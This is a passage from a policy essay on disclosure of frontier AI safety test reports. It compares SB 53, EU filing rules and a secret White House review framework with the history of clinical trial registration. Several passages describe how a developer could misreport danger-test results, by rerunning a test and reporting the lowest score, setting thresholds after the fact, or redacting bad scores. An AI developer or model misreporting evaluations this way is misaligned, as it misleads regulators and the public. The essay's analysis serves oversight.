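The report is due before the release or at the same time. "Release" means making the model available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google's three-week gap over Gemini 2.5 Pro would be hard to defend under this rule, because the public was using the model, whatever the company called it. It would be strange to describe a product with many ordinary users as an evaluation, though a developer might argue that a preview is one.

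SB 53's weakness is that it requires only "summaries". A company doesn't have to report the number of tasks, the harness, the token budget, a margin of error or a sample question. It could probably meet the rule with a few paragraphs, so it would often have nothing to redact.

Where a developer does remove something, it must have one of these grounds:

- protecting its trade secrets
- protecting its cybersecurity
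- public safety
- national security
- complying with a federal or state law

The removal must be necessary for that purpose. The developer must also describe in the published version what kind of information is missing and why, as far as it can without revealing the information, and keep the full text for five years. This description is close to the label on each redaction that SecureBio's and Anthropic's policies lack. A developer that labelled a bad score a trade secret might face a civil penalty, because SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

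Developers' own policies on redaction are looser. Anthropic's reasons for redacting its risk reports include intellectual property, and OpenAI's 2025 framework let it redact or summarize results where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. Intellectual property is broader than trade secrets because it includes patents and copyright, which can protect material that is already public. Anthropic's external reviews, in which reviewers see nearly the full text, go further than SB 53, which does not require anyone outside the company to read the redacted passages.

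The main difference from Europe is that California's Office of Emergency Services does not receive the unredacted model report. Developers send it only reports of critical safety incidents and, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 exempts both from the state's public records law. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature or the federal government, but they must first consider the developer's trade secrets and any security risk (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

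The invented break-in test, which produced scores of 7, 12 and 9 against a threshold of 10, shows where each detail would end up.

| Part of the test | AI Office | European public | Californian public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three scores | All results that bear on the risk | A general description | A summary |
| Tasks, scoring and harness | A description of each, with five random samples | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
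| Token budget | Part of the account of elicitation | Removable as commercially sensitive | Removable as a trade secret, with a note |
| Software flaws that the tasks use | Whatever the samples contain | Removable to protect safeguards | Removable for public safety, with a note |
| Threshold of 10 | Probably, within the argument that the risk is acceptable | A summary of the general risk levels | The general thresholds in the framework |
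| The plan of 1 March | No specific requirement | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |

Neither government would learn when the developer chose 10 unless the developer volunteered this. The AI Office would at least see the other two scores and could ask.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies know most about the technology, so the state lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report adds that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. For test reports, the checking is weaker than the disclosure. An investigator could compare the published and full versions years later, but by then the model would probably be long out of use.

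In August 2025, while the bill was before the legislature, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom that California should treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code or made a safety agreement with the federal government. This was an objection to duplicate requirements. It also undercuts any claim by OpenAI that regulators can't be trusted with its test results, because the company was offering to replace the looser public filing with the stricter private one.

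### The unpublished framework in Washington

Anyone can read the California and EU rules, and only some of the answers are secret. The White House, by contrast, kept its own rules secret. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework for reviewing powerful AI models before release, and officials completed it by their deadline of 1 August. They then previewed it to selected technology companies but did not publish it, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, which drew on reporting by Semafor. The preview mostly left out smaller developers and those that release their models openly.

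More than 25 organisations wrote to ask for its release, including Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and Public Citizen and Free Press on the left. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the text and the legal authority behind it.

Review under the framework is voluntary, after earlier plans for a compulsory 90-day review had shrunk to a voluntary 30 days. Even so, it helps a company to know the rules early. Suppose the reviewers want a version of the model that almost never refuses, records of past tests and two engineers on call. A company that saw the preview can prepare all this while the model is still training. One that didn't may learn of these requirements only when its model is finished, and then need three weeks to meet them. It must either launch late, or launch without a review and explain to cautious customers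 why its larger rival has one.

Companies at the preview could also ask officials to change a rule, and outsiders cannot tell whether they did. After a review, a company can advertise that its model went through one, but its customers cannot find out how demanding it was.

Developers of open models have the most to gain from knowing before release what a reviewer would look for, because they can't easily withdraw a model once anyone can download it.

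Some of this may be innocent. The largest developers make most of the models the framework is for, so officials would naturally brief them first, and a small company with no frontier model loses little by waiting. That would explain a selective preview, but it is a weak reason to withhold the finished text from everyone else.

The Next Web gives the best argument for secrecy, one the administration had not made publicly. A published framework would tell capable adversaries what the reviewers check and what they don't. This argument would apply to the tasks and pass marks, but not to who conducts the review, which models qualify, how long it takes or which documents a developer must bring. The Next Web points out that such facts reveal little to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum divides biological test reports in much the same way, with the type of test made public and the private questions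 withheld. Trade secrecy is an even weaker reason here, because the rules belong to the government, not to a company.

### Which objections a private filing removes

The European case is the best evidence that filing reports privately can address developers' objection about trade secrets. Leading developers agreed to give the AI Office information about training and architecture that they won't let evaluators publish. The public doesn't know how much they send, and developers that signed willingly may still submit reports with little detail.

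A confidential file can also leak or be stolen, or an official who has read it can leave for a competitor. The risk grows with each government that holds an unredacted copy, so OpenAI's complaint about duplication is stronger as a point about security than as one about paperwork. Governments could reduce the risk by accepting one another's filings, or by having officials read the most sensitive pages on the company's premises, as METR's staff did at OpenAI.

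Private filing helps with hazardous details for the same reason, but only if the receiving office can store them safely. Five random model outputs from a test on biological weapons need much better protection than a company's revenue forecast. A regulator could ask to see the most dangerous samples without keeping them.

The complaints that remained in Europe were about the breadth of the duties, copyright and the public summary of training data. Making test reports shorter or more private would resolve none of them, so they are poor reasons for leaving the margin of error or the token budget out of a report to the AI Office.

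Private filing leaves the public uninformed. The AI Office could fix much of this by publishing a short statement for each model on whether the report arrived on time, whether any section was missing, whether outside evaluators took part, and whether the company's public summary fairly represents the full version. None of this would reveal a trade secret or help an attacker, so a developer that objected would have to give another reason. California would need to see the unredacted text before it could do the same, and could get it by requiring developers to file the unredacted copies they already have to keep for five years.

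A statement from the White House reviewers would be less useful until the framework is public, because readers would know that a model had passed but not what passing required.

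## How drug companies' objections to trial registration fared

From 2004 to 2007, in a dispute over clinical trials, drug companies also offered private filing in place of publication. They feared that a public registry of trial plans would expose commercial secrets, much as AI developers now fear that test reports will. The companies lost most of the argument, and researchers have since had about twenty years to study the results.

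A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, usually by comparing those who get it with those who don't. Before it starts, the researchers choose a primary outcome, the measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, such as deaths within a year. They also choose secondary outcomes, which count for less. To register the trial, they enter these choices in a public database. A registry entry is therefore a short, public version of a fixed protocol.

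### The editors' rule and the companies' offer

In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), accusing it of withholding negative information about prescribing its antidepressant Paxil to children. *Registering transparency*, a history of trial registration (Fernández-González, 2023), quotes a 1998 company memo warning that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to admit that one of the Paxil trials had not demonstrated efficacy. The 2001 article reporting that trial called the drug well tolerated and effective in adolescents.

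Three months after the lawsuit, 11 medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would consider a trial only if its researchers had registered it by the time they enrolled the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and older trials had until 13 September to register. The journals' joint statement, *Clinical Trial Registration* (DeAngelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004), predicted that companies would complain about bureaucratic delay and the loss of their competitive edge. The editors did not deny that disclosure had drawbacks, but they argued that greater public confidence in research would make up for them. They had no data to support this.

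The industry replied in January 2005 with the *Joint Position on the Disclosure of Clinical Trial Information*, in which four drug industry associations (EFPIA, IFPMA, JPMA and PhRMA) promised to register all but exploratory trials within 21 days of the start of enrolment. But the list of items to publish included neither the drug's name nor the primary outcome. The associations were willing to explore putting further details in a secure, non-public database that journals could consult when a company wanted to publish.

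At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting that April, participants agreed on 20 items that every entry should contain. The companies objected to publishing five of them automatically. Krleža-Jerić (2005), in *Clinical Trial Registration*, pointed out that only ten of the 20 items describe the trial itself, so the companies wanted to be able to withhold half of the useful information. Without the five items, a reader might learn that someone was running a breast cancer trial but not what the treatment was or how the researchers would judge success. Krleža-Jerić also asked who would approve a company's reason for secrecy and decide when it should end.

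The five items have close counterparts in the invented break-in test.

| Item the drug companies wanted to withhold | Counterpart in the break-in test | What a rival or attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Official scientific title | "Can the model break into a company's network on its own?" | That the developer tests for hacking ability |
| Name of the drug | Model version | That a new model is coming |
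| Target sample size | 40 tasks, three attempts at each | Almost nothing |
| Primary outcome | Number of tasks solved, with 10 as the threshold for delay | What score the developer considers dangerous |
| Key secondary outcomes | Number of apparent successes that reviewers strike out | Almost nothing |

None of these entries would reveal the software flaws or the developer's training methods. The model's name is the most commercially sensitive entry, but the editors faced the same problem with drugs. In their list of the 20 items, they accepted a company serial number for a drug that was not yet on sale (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005, *Update on Trials Registration*). An AI developer could likewise register a test of an unannounced model under a code number and reveal the name at launch.

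### What happened when the journals insisted

Some companies had been entering phrases such as "investigational drug" in place of the drug's name on ClinicalTrials.gov, the existing American registry. The editors complained about this in May 2005 and warned that they would treat such entries as inadequate.

According to Cancer World (2017), Merck had used a vague phrase of this kind for 120 of its 132 registered trials that month. By October it had named the drug in all 52 of its new trials and in all but one of the older ones. GSK still used vague entries for 20% of its trials, and Pfizer withheld the drug's name in 10%.

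Merck changed its practice within five months, a period that included the journals' deadline for registering older trials. It evidently decided that publishing in those journals mattered more than keeping the names of its drugs out of the registry. This suggests that Merck had little to lose by naming most of those drugs, though disclosure may still have done some harm.

GSK defended its record in *Clinical Trials Registration* (Rockhold and Krall, 2006), writing that in September 2004 it had become the first company to publish results from all its trials of marketed medicines on a public register. Fernández-González notes that the settlement of the Paxil lawsuit required GSK to post its trials and their results. GSK also asked the WHO to concentrate on results, because those affect patients' care. But results alone can't show whether a company changed the primary outcome after seeing the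 data.

### The WHO's decision on delay

Fleck's *No delayed disclosure for registration of clinical trials* reported that on 19 May 2006 the WHO decided sponsors should disclose all 20 items when they registered a trial and before they recruited anyone. The rule covered early trials on healthy volunteers, which the editors had exempted. Two months earlier, an early trial in London had left six volunteers critically ill. But the WHO could not force anyone to comply.

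The companies' most concrete argument concerned patents. Publishing details of an invention before filing can make it impossible to patent in some countries, so a company might have to file early because of a registry entry. A patent lasts for a fixed period from the date of filing, so a company that filed a year early could lose a year of protected sales, which is a great deal of money for a successful drug.

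Andrew Freeman of GSK told Humphreys, in *Clinical trials initiative*, that early disclosure could prevent a patent "in rare circumstances". That might justify an exception in those cases, but it was a weak reason to let companies decide when to withhold five items.

In *The Lancet*, the WHO's project team gave three reasons for rejecting delayed disclosure, as quoted in Health Care Renewal's blog post *WHO Calls for Transparency in Clinical Research* (2006). Some companies already disclosed every outcome while others disclosed none, so it was unclear which disclosures really threatened them. Commercial intelligence services sold much of the supposedly secret information. There was also "no convincing evidence" that disclosure harmed competition or innovation.

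Davina Ghersi, a researcher at the University of Sydney, told Humphreys that none of the objectors had been able to give a concrete example of harm from full disclosure at registration. Companies had been registering trials for serious diseases on ClinicalTrials.gov since 2000, so the objectors had had some time to find one. But many of those entries were vague, and companies that left out a drug's name could hardly have been harmed by disclosing it.

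No well-documented case of the harm that companies feared seems to have emerged since. Cases would be hard to detect, because a company that abandons a project for fear of imitators leaves no public record of its reason. But companies that suffered harm would have had good reason to publicise it while the rules were still under debate.

The industry narrowed its position. EFPIA, IFPMA, JPMA and PhRMA's *Joint Position on the Disclosure of Clinical Trial Information* (2009) adopted the WHO's 20 items as its aim. The associations still reserved the right to delay the five disputed items "exceptionally", until any regulator had approved the drug for the condition under study. In the meantime, regulators and ethics committees would receive everything.

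### The 2007 law and its enforcement

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 made much of this compulsory in the United States. Companies must register most drug trials beyond the earliest phase within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The entry must include the drug's name, the target number of patients, and the primary and secondary outcomes. These are four of the five disputed items, and Congress gave companies no right to delay them.

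Medical device makers did better, since a device's registry entry can stay private until regulators clear or approve the device. Congress also let companies postpone publishing results for products not yet on the market. These are limited versions of what the drug industry had wanted, and they show that lawmakers can allow delay for a particular kind of product without allowing it for every company that asks.

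The number of trials registered each year rose from 3,294 in 2004 to 23,384 in 2013 (Viergever, 2015). In India and Japan, the rise came only after local authorities encouraged and enforced registration. Many of the new entries came from universities and public bodies, so the total does not show how well companies complied.

Compliance with the rules on publishing results was much worse. *Rationale for WHO's New Position Calling for Prompt Reporting and Public Disclosure* (Moorthy, Karam and colleagues, 2015) described "a strong body of evidence" that researchers were failing to report results as required. The 2007 law allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not send its first formal notice of non-compliance until April 2021. The journals had checked entries from the start because they could simply reject a paper, whereas the FDA had to pursue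 each missing result separately.

### Registered outcomes against published ones

Once trial plans were public, anyone could compare them with the published articles. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, a 2019 study, randomly selected 1,488 of 29,749 articles from two medical databases and, from these, checked 559 trials against the registries.

Researchers had not registered four of those trials, had registered 92 only after finishing them, and had registered 74 without a clear primary outcome. Of the remaining 389 trials, 130 (33.4%) had a published article that differed from the registry on at least one primary outcome. In 66 trials, the most common case, the article omitted a registered primary outcome or did not label it as primary. In another 40, the article introduced a new outcome.

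Studies of other samples found somewhat lower rates. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found a rate of 26% among 413 trials, with another 13% having plans too vague to compare. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, which covered journals on digestive and liver diseases, found a rate of 26.7% among 285 trials.

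A discrepancy isn't necessarily misconduct, since researchers may have changed an outcome for a good reason, such as a faulty measuring device, and some differences concerned only the timing of a measurement. The mismatches come from both academic and company trials. But journals kept publishing articles that didn't match their plans, so the registry made changes visible without stopping them. Someone would need to compare an AI test plan with the model report.

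### Fifty-five heart trials

Registration might also change how often trials appear to succeed. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) at a direct cost of more than $500,000 a year each. Researchers publish nearly all trials of that size, so publication bias was a small problem.

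Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, two (8%) did. None of the earlier trials had a registry entry before publication, and all the later ones did.

Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers could have chosen their main outcome after seeing the data, as many as 14 of the 25 (56%) might have claimed success, almost exactly the earlier rate.

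This result doesn't prove that registration caused the fall, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that it did. They note that the sample is small and that other things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and the heart institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out one explanation, that later trials more often compared new drugs with effective old ones, because about 60% of the trials used a placebo in both periods.

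Kaplan and Irvin also counted a trial as registered if its entry existed before publication, even if the trial had already begun. By their own list, 18 of the 25 later trials had started by 1999, before ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public in February 2000, so registration can't have influenced their original design. It could still have discouraged researchers from switching outcomes when they wrote up the results, but better internal planning may explain much of the change.

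For AI testing, the most useful finding is the 12 trials that showed a benefit on an outcome other than the main one, because it doesn't depend on comparing two periods. These trials show how easily a large study with many measurements can produce a favourable number even when its main result is disappointing. A developer that runs many tests on a model can likewise choose to highlight the favourable scores.

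### Trials that plan their own changes

Drug researchers also have to change trials that are under way, and they often do so through adaptive trials. They specify in the protocol, in advance, which parts may change as data arrive and what will trigger each change. They might drop a dose that isn't working, enrol more patients, or stop early because the benefit is already clear.

Researchers have to set the rules for checking results before a trial starts, because repeated checking makes false successes more likely. If they test a useless drug once at the usual 5% level, it has a 5% chance of passing. If they test it each time another fifth of the patients have been assessed, and stop at the first pass, its chance rises to about 14%. One standard correction is to require a result at about the 1.6% level at every check, which brings the overall chance back to 5%.

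The same arithmetic applies to a developer that wants a low score on a danger test. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of scoring below the threshold in any one run, a developer that runs the test three times and reports the lowest score has a 49% chance of reporting a passing score. A protocol that allows reruns therefore has to specify in advance how the scores will count.

RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19, is a good test of the speed objection. Its researchers drafted the protocol on 10 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient nine days later. On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those who received only usual care.

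The protocol fixed the primary outcome, death within 28 days, but left the list of treatments open. The researchers added hydroxychloroquine within days and tocilizumab, an arthritis drug, in April, each through a dated new version of the protocol. They couldn't say at first how many patients they would need, because nobody knew what share of hospital patients would die. The steering committee later set the number without having seen the results, while an independent committee monitored the data. AI testers could divide the work the same way, so that the people who approve an amendment don't know which way it will move the score.

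RECOVERY had unusual advantages. Regulators and ethics reviewers approved it in days because of the emergency, while most trials take far longer to start. The first treatments were existing drugs with known risks, and hospital staff had to collect little information on each patient.

The dexamethasone result also came 89 days after the first patient, while preparation took nine days. This supports the developers' complaint about running tests, since a model typically leads for only 35 business days. But it does little to support their complaint about planning, because planning took much less time than running the trial, even in an emergency.

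### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A drug stays the same during its trial, and doctors later prescribe the same molecule. An AI model can change before and after its launch, so a registered result goes out of date much sooner. A registry entry for an AI test would therefore have to specify which versions it covers and when a change requires a new test.

The deadlines would have to be different too. A 21-day deadline is short for a drug trial that lasts years, but outside testers have often had access to a model for less time than that. Developers would have to register a test before the first run, because otherwise the entry could appear after the result.

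Published AI test questions can end up in training data and help a model pass, whereas publishing a trial's primary outcome doesn't improve patients' results. The comparison with drug trials therefore supports publishing the number of tasks, their general type and the scoring rule, but not the tasks themselves.

Developers can keep tasks private and still prove that they didn't change them later. They can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If testers register the hash of their 40 tasks on 1 March, an auditor who receives the tasks in June can recalculate the hash and confirm that the tasks are the same. The auditor still has to judge whether the tasks are any good.

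The five items drug companies wanted to withhold were commercially sensitive, but publishing them would not have endangered the public. The WHO's decision therefore offers no guidance on how to handle hazardous details in an AI test.

Drug regulators also have much more power than AI regulators. According to the National Academies' *Current Registry Activities*, the FDA reviews a trial's hypothesis, protocol and outcomes before any person receives a new compound, and it can later refuse to approve the drug. AI developers mostly launch models without anyone's permission, although the European Commission can now restrict a model or order its recall. Developers publish their own model reports, so no journal editor can reject one for lacking a plan. A purely voluntary registry for AI tests would probably attract vague entries like those companies gave ClinicalTrials.gov before the journals objected.

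Public registration was still necessary despite the FDA's power. The agency had long received trial protocols and data privately, but it had no control over what companies published in journals, so doctors could still read a misleading article about Paxil. Customers could be misled in the same way if AI developers filed their test reports only with a regulator.
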